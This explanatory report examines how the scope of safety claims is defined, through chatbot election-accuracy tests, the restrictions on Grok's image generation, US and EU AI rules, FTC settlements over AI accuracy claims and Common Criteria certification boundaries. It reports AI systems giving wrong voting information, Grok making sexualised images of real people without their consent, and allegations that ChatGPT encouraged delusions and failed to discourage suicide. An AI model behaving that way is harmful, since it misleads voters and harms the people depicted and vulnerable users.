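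The same update also gives scores that aren't tied to a deployment surface. On 600 election prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time. The prompts tested whether Claude follows Anthropic's usage policy. Half were harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and half were legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. A model could therefore score 100% and still get a third of voting questions wrong.

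The claim about web search is closer to what the nonprofit tested. Across more than 600 questions about the midterms, Opus 4.7 started a web search 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Anthropic concluded that people asking about the midterms are "consistently routed to up-to-date information", which goes further than the measurement. The conclusion holds only where web search is on, and API developers have to turn it on themselves. A model can also start a search without finding the right page or repeating it correctly.

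If Claude searched for 92% of questions and got all of those right, at most 8% of its answers could be wrong. The testers found an error rate about four times that. Differences between their questions and Anthropic's could explain the gap, but it is more likely that search was off for much of the test or that Claude often gave wrong answers after searching. A similar error rate on the web interface would support the second explanation and would mean that the deployment path explains little of the error rate.

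Anthropic's objection still has some merit because grading only the text of an answer ignores the banner displayed next to it. A voter on claude.ai who gets the wrong deadline may also see a link to TurboVote, while a voter using another company's app gets only the wrong deadline. The risk could therefore differ between the two paths even if their answers are equally inaccurate.

The testers could have avoided much of the dispute by reporting the two interfaces separately. Gardner's summary calls the product "Claude" throughout and gives neither the interface nor the model version. By contrast, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the disinformation research organisation ISD, names the default consumer models it tested from six developers, including Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model answered 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones per state. A company would find it harder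 to dismiss those results as coming from the wrong deployment path.

The date of a test can also limit what it shows about ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in an October 20 update that voting information from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, was now live in ChatGPT in the US. An error rate measured in early October might therefore be a poor guide to ChatGPT's accuracy on Election Day. The announcement also provides no assurance about apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

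After the election, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) stated in a heading that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. Its usage figures come from US conversations on claude.ai. On Election Day, more than 5% of those conversations were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), from mid-October, reported a share of 0.51%. These figures make the consumer app an important path to get right, but they leave out people who asked Claude about voting through another company's product.

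### The same dispute in 2024

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, had a similar argument with the companies two years earlier. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information*, more than 40 election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to 26 questions. Majorities of the raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate. None of the models correctly said that Texas voters can't wear a MAGA hat to the polls, and Llama 2 said that Californians could vote by text message.

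The testers had reached all five models through APIs, and said in their report that the chatbot versions might do better or worse. Meta's spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would use Meta AI. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot, and Anthropic said its new election pop-up wouldn't appear through the API.

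Proof News then put six of the questions to the consumer chatbots. According to its report, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Meta AI answered every one with a link to a government website, and Gemini told users to try a Google search. These answers weren't very informative, but they weren't inaccurate. Meta and Google were right that the API results didn't describe their apps.

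The defence worked less well for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic promised the pop-up in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), which it published after the API test, so the pop-up's absence from that test didn't show a broken promise. But when Proof News tried the app, Claude never suggested TurboVote. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" that had delayed the rollout. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT would send users to CanIVote.org, but it never did, even when asked a question that OpenAI had given as an example. Both failures occurred on the deployment path that the promises covered, but neither company had given a start date, so it was hard to show that either promise was already broken.

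Claude and ChatGPT answered some questions better in the app than through the API, including the one about the hat. This is weak evidence that the app made the difference, because the models had changed too. The API test used GPT-4, while the app test used ChatGPT 3.5. Claude 3 Sonnet, which answered in the app, wasn't out yet when the experts rated Claude in January. The companies had also seen the questions before the app test.

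Meta's reply didn't address people who used Llama 2 outside Meta's own products. Proof News pointed out that chatbots on other companies' websites, such as Poe, ran on Llama 2, and that Meta had promoted the model's safety testing at its release. The results may have been meaningless for Meta AI, but they were relevant to anyone asking a Llama 2 chatbot where to vote. Meta's developer guide made developers responsible for assessing the risks of their own applications and didn't mention elections.

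### Grok's image restrictions

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The estimate comes from X data, so it leaves out images people made privately elsewhere.

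The restrictions came in two steps. By January 9, Grok was telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone Grok app still made images for people without a subscription. Within X, according to TechSpot, the limit stopped free users only when they made their request in a public reply to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app.

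On January 14, X announced broader measures. The Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and X would block all users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Matthews (2026) quotes the wording, which covers images made "via the Grok account and in Grok in X". X's post didn't mention the separate Grok website.

Other accounts of the change were less exact. Musk asked on X whether anyone could "break Grok image moderation", without limiting the question to one way of accessing Grok. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, described the measures as restrictions on the chatbot. Someone who read only that headline or Musk's post could easily have believed that the app and website had changed too.

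| Where people used Grok | January 9 limit | January 14 measures | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Paying users only | Covered | Far fewer sexualised images |
| Other Grok features in X | Not covered | Covered where such images are illegal | No clear result |
| Standalone app and website | App not covered | Not named | Still produced sexualised images of real people |

Two groups of testers provided the evidence for the last row. Matthews cites a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics who could still generate photorealistic nudity on Grok.com and put a person from an uploaded photo in a bikini. Diciu describes a test in which *Guardian* journalists used the standalone version to turn photos of clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis. The journalists could then post the clips on X.

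Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the largest of these tests, which Reuters ran. Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded photos of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and told Grok that the people in them hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests every time, so refusing them was technically feasible.

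The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the same flood of images. The restrictions therefore worked best on the part of the service that X had named most clearly. It's unclear how many of the 74 successful prompts broke X's promise, because the article attributes them to "the Grok chatbot" without specifying whether the reporters used it inside X, in the app or on the website. It also doesn't separate the British results from the American ones. X was blocking such images in the UK, so a British result inside X would count against its claim, while one from the website would fall outside it.

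Desmarais (2026) reports another analysis from mid-January, in which a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content it examined. This is weaker evidence that the restrictions failed. They applied to images of real people, and Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult content, so an explicit picture of an invented character didn't break them.

The scope of X's claim does explain the failures in the app and on the website, because X hadn't promised anything there. But which Grok product someone used made no difference to the woman whose photo they altered, especially if the result ended up on X anyway. Because X's claim was narrow, it could be partly true without solving the problem that had prompted it.

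### What US state laws require developers to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must list the model's output modalities, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

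These are useful parts of a scope statement, but they leave out most of the deployment path. The law requires developers to list a model's output modalities but not its input modalities, so they can list a model that reads photographs and writes text as producing text. They don't have to list surfaces or endpoints. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but they don't have to report which configuration they tested.

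SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

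Suppose a large developer announces that it filters every request for help with biological weapons, but one of its endpoints has no filter. If the gap is material, the statement could break the law even if the filter works perfectly on every other endpoint. The exemption might protect the developer if its staff reasonably believed that the filter was running.

This ban wouldn't normally cover the election answers or Grok's images. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim about voting information is far outside this definition. The law also doesn't cover companies that only build apps on someone else's model or only sell filters.

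New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) lists duties for large developers that resemble California's, including publishing safety frameworks, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about their safety documents. "Omissions" fits scope problems well because the statement is usually true but leaves out a test condition. Amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to California's text.

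Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor who can see the test records could compare a published number with the configuration that produced it, which readers of a system card can't do. The audits could therefore be more useful than another disclosure form. Whether they catch overclaims will depend on how closely auditors look at individual public statements.

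### Promotional claims under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act connects advertising to legal duties more directly. It regulates a system largely according to its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". Regulators determine that purpose from the instructions, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements".

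A company can therefore widen its obligations through its advertising. Suppose a developer builds a tool for sorting job applications, tests it only in English, and then advertises it for recruitment in any language. The act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the testing has to suit the tool's intended purpose, which the advertisement has made multilingual. The developer couldn't easily defend itself by pointing out that the technical file mentioned only English.

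Providers of high-risk systems must also declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. The instructions must state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might change it. Stating only "95% accurate" wouldn't be enough if the provider knew that scanned documents lowered the score. This comes close to a legal duty to publish a claim with its conditions.

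The act also covers customers who change a system's purpose. A business that uses a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. Companies that build on an API therefore have a strong reason to find out what the model's developer tested.

These duties have limits. A general chatbot that answers questions about polling stations probably isn't high-risk, since the act's election category covers systems intended to influence how people vote. EU lawmakers also agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules from that August to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate obligations since August 2025. They must tell businesses that build on their models about each model's supported inputs and outputs and its "methods of distribution", but they don't have to publish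 this information.

### Evidence and small print in US advertising law

In the US, consumer-protection law covers many more AI claims than the frontier-model statutes do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices in most industries. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it's likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The company doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

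The FTC's 1984 policy on substantiation adds that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before they make them. A company that advertises a detection rate must therefore have tested it beforehand. If the advertisement refers to specific evidence, such as a laboratory test, the company must have at least that evidence. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the product, the harm from a false claim and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

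The evidence also has to match the claim. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022) describes advertisers whose studies are valid but don't support their claims, for example because a study used a different dose from the one advertised. An advertisement for one AI endpoint that cites a refusal rate measured on another has the same defect, though the guidance covers only health products.

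Small print can limit a claim but can't reverse it. The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013) explains that a disclosure "cannot cure a false claim", and that an advertisement is still deceptive if its disclosure contradicts a material claim. The 1983 statement warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The condition in "Blocks 88% of harmful text in our English-language test" narrows the claim, whereas a footnote excluding conversations in Zulu would contradict the claim "Protects every conversation".

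AWS's heading about a consistent level of safety across all applications and models has a similar problem, but the legal answer is less clear. When a company addresses a specific audience, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that audience would understand the claim. AWS sells to software teams, who can be expected to read more documentation than ordinary consumers. That helps AWS if the limits are easy to find, but much less if they are scattered across pages that contradict each other, or if an executive relies on the heading and never opens the documentation.

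In 2012, the FTC settled with five window companies over their energy-savings claims and published research on how consumers understood an advertisement promising savings of "up to 47%". The agency said advertisers who use "up to" should be able to show that consumers are likely to get the maximum result under normal circumstances. A filter vendor whose best score comes from one setting and one category of harm would struggle to meet that standard.

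### Four settlements over AI claims

The settlement closest to a pure scope problem involved Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that Workado had built the tool to classify academic writing but marketed it for a much wider range of material. In independent testing on general-purpose text, the tool was 53% accurate, which is barely better than guessing if half the test items were AI-written. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and notify eligible customers.

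A good result on academic text wouldn't have supported the claim, because blog posts were outside the conditions in which the tool worked. Workado could have honestly advertised a narrower product, though probably to fewer customers.

Evolv Technologies sells AI-based security scanners to schools and other customers. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. According to the complaint, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used the knife to stab a student. Under the settlement, Evolv may not make misleading claims about what its scanners detect or how often they raise false alarms, and it had to let certain school customers cancel their contracts.

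The main problem here was that "all weapons" was too broad, but the scanner's configuration also contributed. Operators can make a scanner more sensitive, which helps it catch knives but also makes it stop more students carrying laptops. If a vendor quotes the best detection rate from one setting and the best false-alarm rate from another, no school can get both rates at once.

IntelliVision allegedly lacked evidence for its claims about its facial recognition software, even for ordinary use. The company said that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision couldn't support either claim, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people rather than the "millions of faces" it advertised. The final order of January 2025 requires competent and reliable testing before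 the company makes claims about accuracy or bias. IntelliVision must also record the dates and methods of those tests and the number and source of the images, along with other details that a reader needs to work out a claim's scope.

Texas brought the case closest to language model safety. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was likely inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. In the September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed either to explain what any such measurement it advertises means and how it was calculated, or to have an independent auditor substantiate it. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

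The number was ambitious and hard to interpret. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". If a wrong drug dose counts only when it injures the patient, the rate could be tiny even though the summaries are unsafe to rely on.

All four cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true or how much evidence an AI claim needs. The settlements bind only the companies that signed them. Still, the three FTC cases span administrations of both parties, which suggests that demanding evidence for accuracy claims isn't tied to one party's view of AI. A later section covers FTC actions against companies that overstated their security certifications.

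### The state suits against OpenAI

Some pending cases concern much broader safety claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

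A dispute about a word like "safe" is harder to settle than one about a detection rate. Courts often treat vague praise as puffery, meaning that no reasonable buyer would take it as a factual promise. OpenAI could argue that a general assurance of safety did not promise that every conversation would go well. The states could answer that a parent told that a product is safe for teenagers would take that as fact. If a court agrees with the states, a refusal rate for the underlying model would settle very little, and the court will have to examine evidence about the product teenagers used, including its age checks and the safeguards running at the time.

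## How does Common Criteria bound what a certificate covers?

The courts in the OpenAI cases may have to decide after the fact which product a promise of safety covered. Common Criteria requires the vendor of a computer product to specify this in writing before an independent laboratory tests the product. The certificate applies to an exact version, under stated settings and assumptions about where customers use it.

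*Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 1* (Common Criteria Maintenance Board [CCMB], 2022) defines the general model. The full standard, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, has five parts, two of which are catalogues of requirements for vendors to choose from. A companion volume, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CCMB, 2022), lists what evaluators must check.

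The Common Criteria rules also have versions. The CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) is 263 pages long, and many of its corrections are mandatory. European bodies may also keep issuing certificates under the 2017 edition until the end of 2027. Two products can therefore both be "Common Criteria certified" under different rules, and each product's paperwork has to identify the edition used.

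### Who evaluates and who certifies

Common Criteria supplies the criteria and leaves the legal arrangements to national or regional schemes. The EU's scheme is called EUCC, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out its procedure:

1. The vendor writes a security target, the document that defines what the laboratory will evaluate, and hands over evidence such as designs and, where necessary, source code.
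2. An accredited laboratory checks the security target itself. If this document fails, the product can't pass.
3. The laboratory tests the product against the security target, looks for exploitable weaknesses and writes a technical report.
4. A separate certification body reviews the laboratory's work. If it has no objection, it issues the certificate and a public certification report.
5. A national authority supervises the laboratory, the certification body and the vendor.

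EUCC doesn't allow vendors to assess their own products. For certificates at its upper level, "high", the national authority must also authorise the laboratory and the certification body, after interviews and a review of at least one pilot job.

Other countries run their own schemes, and countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. A vendor can then sell in several countries without repeating the evaluation in each. Recognition doesn't extend what a certificate covers. If a laboratory examined only part of a product, other governments are accepting a result about only that part.

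Recognition also does not establish that the product suits a given buyer. The CCMB treats the decision to put a product into operation as a separate step, in which the buyer also considers factors such as staff, buildings and procedures.

### What the vendor promises

Six terms do most of the work. The examples in the table are for an imaginary firewall, a product that filters network traffic.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
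|---|---|---|
| Target of evaluation (TOE) | The exact product, or part of one, that the laboratory evaluates | Version 4.1 of the firewall's software |
| Security target | The document that defines the TOE, its assumptions and the security claims made for it | The vendor's document for version 4.1 |
| Protection profile | A statement of security needs for a type of product, independent of any vendor's design | What buyers need from any firewall |
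| Functional requirement | Something the TOE must do | Block traffic that no rule permits |
| Assurance requirement | Something the developer or evaluator must do to justify confidence in the TOE | Test the filter and search for weaknesses |
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | A predefined package of assurance requirements that marks a point on a scale | EAL3 |

A security target is structured as an argument. It starts with the threats, any security policies the product must enforce, and the assumptions about its surroundings. It then divides the solution between the target of evaluation (TOE) and its operational environment, everything outside the TOE's boundary. The vendor translates the TOE's share into functional requirements, using the standard catalogue where possible so readers can compare products.

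The conclusion is that the TOE and its environment together counter the listed threats if the TOE meets its functional requirements and the environment meets the requirements set for it. The laboratory investigates whether the TOE meets its requirements. For the environment, it checks only that the requirements are stated and make sense, and each customer is responsible for meeting them.

### What an assurance level leaves out

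The assurance level describes how thoroughly the evaluators had to examine the target of evaluation (TOE), which can be a very small part of the product. People often quote the level as if it were a grade for the whole product. Suppose one vendor has only its firewall's address-translation feature examined at a high level, while a competitor has its entire firewall examined at a lower one. The first vendor's certificate lists the higher assurance level but provides no evidence about whether the firewall blocks attacks.

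The CCMB's text explicitly limits assurance requirements to whether the TOE matches its security target. They play no role in whether the claims cover the security problem. Raising the assurance level gives a buyer more confidence in the same claims, and the vendor has to change the security target to add new ones.

One family of assurance requirements, AVA_VAN, covers the search for vulnerabilities, and its levels indicate how much resistance to attackers the evaluators looked for. Under EUCC, a certificate is "substantial" at AVA_VAN level 1 or 2 and "high" at levels 3 to 5. For "high", the laboratory must be able to assess resistance to state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

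A product can therefore pass with a weakness that only an attacker stronger than the one assumed in the security target could exploit. The standard's term for such a weakness is "residual vulnerability." Even an evaluation at the highest level doesn't cover threats that the vendor left out of the security target. For example, a card might resist an expert with laboratory equipment even though its security target doesn't mention dishonest administrators.

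Under the 2022 edition, evaluators may apply different assurance requirements to different parts of one TOE, which makes it riskier to quote a level alone. Separate requirements make sense for a product whose key storage needs closer examination than its other features. But a brochure that gives only the key storage's level would overstate the assurance of the rest.

### From product name to evaluated configuration

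Part 1 illustrates its rules with an invented product, MauveCorp's MauveRAM database. The table combines that example with others from Part 1, such as the hardware and the assumptions, and adds a few hypothetical details, including the treatment of biometric login.

| Part of the security target | Entry for the invented database |
|---|---|
| TOE reference | MauveCorp MauveRAM Database v5.12 |
| Overview | A database for networks, with up to 1,024 simultaneous users |
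| Physical scope | The database server software, as a download with a unique identifier, and its setup guide |
| Logical scope | Password and token login, access control, audit records and rollback of transactions |
| Product features not evaluated | Biometric login |
| Outside the TOE | The remote client software, the operating system and the server |
| Required hardware | A 64-bit server with two quad-core processors and at least 16 GB of memory |
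| Assumptions | Users don't write down their passwords; the database isn't connected to an untrusted network |
| User guidance | Turn biometric login off before use |

The TOE reference identifies the TOE by developer, name and version. The security target has its own version number and date, since a vendor may revise the document or have the same TOE evaluated more than once. The overview is a few paragraphs long and helps buyers decide whether to read further. The physical and logical descriptions must leave no doubt about whether a given component or feature is inside the boundary.

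User guidance is part of the TOE. Most products have many settings, and some combinations would invalidate the security claims. The guidance for the TOE can therefore be stricter than the product's ordinary manual, and may permit only one configuration. If it permits several, each must meet the requirements.

Suppose four banks buy the database. The first installs version 5.13, which is not the evaluated version. The second lets staff connect through MauveCorp's remote client, which no evaluator examined. The third turns on biometric login, which takes the database out of its evaluated configuration. The fourth has the right software in the right settings but connects the server to the public internet, which violates an assumption behind the certificate. None of the banks can rely fully on the certificate. Their systems may still be secure, but the banks need other evidence of that.

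Assumptions deserve the closest reading because evaluators treat them as true without testing them. A vendor may make them only about the environment, never about the TOE's own behaviour, but the environment can include software inside the same product. If MauveRAM used another company's encryption library and nobody could supply the evidence needed to evaluate it, the library would fall outside the TOE boundary. The security target would then have to state that the environment provides a library that works as intended. A buyer who skipped that line might think the laboratory had checked the encryption.

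The CCMB tells buyers to check three things before they rely on a certificate: that the listed threats match the ones they face, that their environment meets the requirements placed on it, and that they follow the evaluated guidance. If any of these checks fails, the buyer can't count on the associated assurance.

### Rules against misleading descriptions

Common Criteria lets vendors certify part of a product, but Part 1 states that such an evaluation "should not be misrepresented as the evaluation of the entire IT product". Under the methodology, evaluators apply this principle through specific checks on the security target.

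First, a TOE reference may mention a well-known product, but it must make clear which part the laboratory evaluated. If the laboratory evaluated only the login component, MauveCorp couldn't simply call the TOE "MauveRAM Database v5.12".

Evaluators also check whether the stated type of product would mislead an ordinary buyer. Part 1's examples of misleading types include a cash-machine card that can't identify its holder and a firewall that is secure only if everyone connecting through it is benign. The methodology still allows a vendor to certify such a product if the overview adequately discusses the missing function or unusual restriction.

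The rule on individual features is stricter. The overview may describe features the laboratory didn't evaluate, but it must clearly distinguish them from the evaluated ones. After the introduction, the vendor must mark an unevaluated feature as unevaluated each time it comes up. Otherwise, the CCMB's methodology requires a fail verdict on that check. For example, MauveCorp could mention biometric login in its overview, but couldn't include it in the later list of protections without marking it as unevaluated.

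These checks make the security target a much better guide to scope than the product's name, but they don't cover everything a buyer sees. Public catalogues of certified products often list the commercial product instead of the exact TOE, and Part 1 warns that a listing doesn't mean anyone evaluated the whole product. The criteria also contain no procedure for policing a vendor's website or sales staff, so the scheme that issues the certificate must do that.

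### What happens after a patch

A certificate for an exact version starts to go out of date when the vendor changes the software. The rules for handling these changes are called assurance continuity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), an amendment that took effect on 29 December 2025, defined the two main categories of change.

A minor change doesn't adversely affect the certified assurance. Examples are editorial corrections and changes to the TOE's environment that don't alter the TOE itself. The certification body confirms that the change is minor and adds a maintenance report to the original certification report, without issuing a new certificate. A major change may adversely affect the assurance, so the laboratory has to re-evaluate the product. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one.

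The amendment's preamble gives the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. This is logical, since new code can introduce new faults. But suppose researchers find a serious vulnerability in MauveRAM 5.12 and MauveCorp quickly releases a repaired version. Until the re-evaluation is complete, a bank can run either the certified version with a known vulnerability or the repaired version without a certificate. It should almost certainly install the repair, unless it can block the attack some other way. A purchasing rule that required the certified version would then make the bank less safe.

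EUCC eases this problem a little. If a vendor has a patch management procedure, the certification report must list it, along with the result of assessing it. A buyer can then at least learn, before signing a contract, whether anyone has examined how the vendor handles urgent fixes.

The CCMB acknowledges that, after a flaw is discovered, a developer can change the security target so that the flaw falls outside the evaluation, instead of repairing the product. If the flaw were in MauveRAM's token login, the developer could leave that feature out of the revised security target and tell customers to turn it off. The new claim could be accurate, and customers who don't use tokens would lose nothing, but the certificate would cover less under the same product name. Whether the developer repairs the product or changes the security target, the old results may no longer be valid, and keeping the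 assurance requires another evaluation.

A certificate also weakens over time even if the software stays the same, because attackers get better. EUCC certificates last at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. Before a certificate expires, a certification body can order a reassessment against current threats. The body may then confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one with a later expiry date or a different scope.

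### Marks and public statements in the EU

EUCC controls scope in advertising as well as in the security target. Before getting a certificate, the vendor signs a commitment to promote the product as certified only within the certificate's scope. The vendor must also ensure that products sold with reference to the certificate are "strictly identical" to the certified one, and must stop promoting the certification at once if the certificate expires or the certification body suspends or withdraws it.

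The certificate or the certification report has to state unambiguously whether it covers the entire product or only parts of it. MauveCorp could therefore advertise its database server as certified, but it could not put "EUCC certified" on the page for its remote client.

Vendors may also put an official mark and label on a certified product. The *EUCC certification scheme* page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, links to a guide for designing them. The label shows the assurance level, the AVA_VAN level and a certificate number, and has a QR code linking to details of the certification. A buyer therefore first sees the more impressive information, how thoroughly the laboratory worked, and has to follow the link to find out how much of the product it examined. This is probably unavoidable on a label that may be only 5 mm high.

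Since the December 2025 amendment, the certificate number contains the year of the first certificate, even on certificates issued after a later review. This helps people trace a product's history, but the year doesn't show when the product was last examined.

The same amendment makes scope easier to check. ENISA must now publish each certificate's security target, the document that defines the claim, so buyers no longer have to ask the vendor for it. The target must be available in English as well as the original language, although vendors may have sensitive details removed first. The certification report must give the evaluated configuration, the settings used in testing, the assumptions, and any threats relevant to users that the product doesn't counter.

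A vendor that breaks these commitments can lose its certificate. The certification body first sets a deadline of up to 30 days for correcting the breach. If the vendor doesn't propose an adequate remedy, the certificate is suspended or withdrawn, and repeated breaches lead to withdrawal. National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates each year. If they chose 4% at random, a certificate lasting five years would have about an 18% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.96⁵). They choose according to risk, so the chance should be higher for products they consider riskier and lower for the rest. They also act on complaints, which may be more likely than these checks to catch an exaggerated advertisement.

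The commitments bind the applicant that signed them, but not a shop or reseller that overstates the certificate. A buyer misled by such a seller would probably have to rely on ordinary advertising law. The wider framework may also change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers ENISA and EU cybersecurity certification.

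### Drawing the boundary around the easy part

These rules help a reader find the boundary, but they leave much of the choice of where to draw it to the vendor. EUCC allows certification against a security target that the applicant defines. A vendor who wants an impressive certificate at low cost can exclude whatever is hardest to secure.

The most obvious method is to leave out a component. Part 1's examples of permissible TOEs include a smart-card chip without its cryptographic processor and the address-translation part of a firewall alone. A vendor can also keep a component inside the boundary but require customers to turn off its riskiest features.

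Assumptions can narrow a claim without excluding any code from the evaluation. If the security target for a database assumes that all its administrators are trustworthy, the laboratory doesn't need to find out what a dishonest one could do. The vendor can also leave a threat out. Common Criteria takes the security problem as given and doesn't cover how it is derived. Evaluators can object to an unrealistic assumption or an inconsistent document, but they don't decide which threats matter to a particular customer, such as a bank.

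A narrow boundary is often reasonable because evaluation is expensive and some parts may already have certificates. A chip maker can have one chip evaluated and sell it to many card makers, who build on the result instead of repeating the evaluation. Under Part 1's procedures for this kind of layered product, the laboratory still examines how the layers work together. Part 1 has no equivalent procedure for two products that communicate over a network, or for a component embedded in a larger product with no separation between them, so a system built entirely from certified parts isn't automatically certified.

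The CCMB warns in its introduction that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods "can result in meaningless evaluation results", and it leaves evaluation authorities and buyers to guard against this. The disclosure rules help expert buyers, who can read a security target and reject a useless one, but they do much less for someone who sees only a certificate and a level. The same problem appears in the disputes over Windows 2000 and other products, described in the next section.

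### Protection profiles and exact conformance

A protection profile takes away much of an individual vendor's choice about what a certificate covers. Buyers, governments or technical groups write the profile, which sets out what a type of product must do, which threats it must counter and which assumptions are allowed. Vendors then claim conformance to it. Under EUCC, a public authority must certify each profile or approve in advance its certification by another body. The laboratory must also check that the profile is complete, technically sound and effective for its intended use.

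Common Criteria doesn't let a vendor claim partial conformance to a Protection Profile. Each profile specifies which of three types of conformance it requires.

| Type | What the security target may do |
|---|---|
| Demonstrable | Solve the profile's security problem in a different way, if the result is equivalent or more restrictive |
| Strict | Add to the profile's requirements, but not drop any mandatory ones |
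| Exact | Use only the profile's requirements, including any choices it offers |

Under strict conformance, a vendor can't add an assumption that removes a threat the profile expects the product to counter. The CCMB's methodology includes the example of a firewall vendor who wants to assume that the firewall will be connected only to trusted devices. Evaluators must reject this assumption, because untrusted traffic is the reason for having a firewall. The same vendor may add a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between sites, and assume that customers handle its keys securely. That assumption is acceptable because it doesn't remove any of the threats in the profile that the firewall is expected to counter.

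Exact conformance, which entered the standard itself in 2022, is stricter. Apart from options in the profile, the security target must contain exactly the profile's threats, assumptions and requirements. This makes certificates much easier to compare, since two firewall vendors can't each define security to suit their own product. Vendors also can't add claims outside the profile.

But the product may still have those extra features. If the firewall profile doesn't cover VPNs, a vendor using exact conformance can't add the VPN to the evaluated claims, even if the vendor wants the laboratory to examine it. The certificate then reliably covers the standard firewall functions but provides no assurance about the VPN. A looser type of conformance could have produced a more useful certificate for a customer who bought the product mainly for its VPN.

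Common Criteria lets authors add modules to a profile so that a certificate can cover more of a real product. In one of Part 1's examples, authors combine a profile for an operating system or a mobile device with modules for Bluetooth, wireless networking or both, which gives six possible sets of requirements. Someone must first write each module, and under exact conformance the other authors must approve the combination in advance. Profiles can also contain optional requirements, so even two products with exact conformance to the same profile may have different claims.

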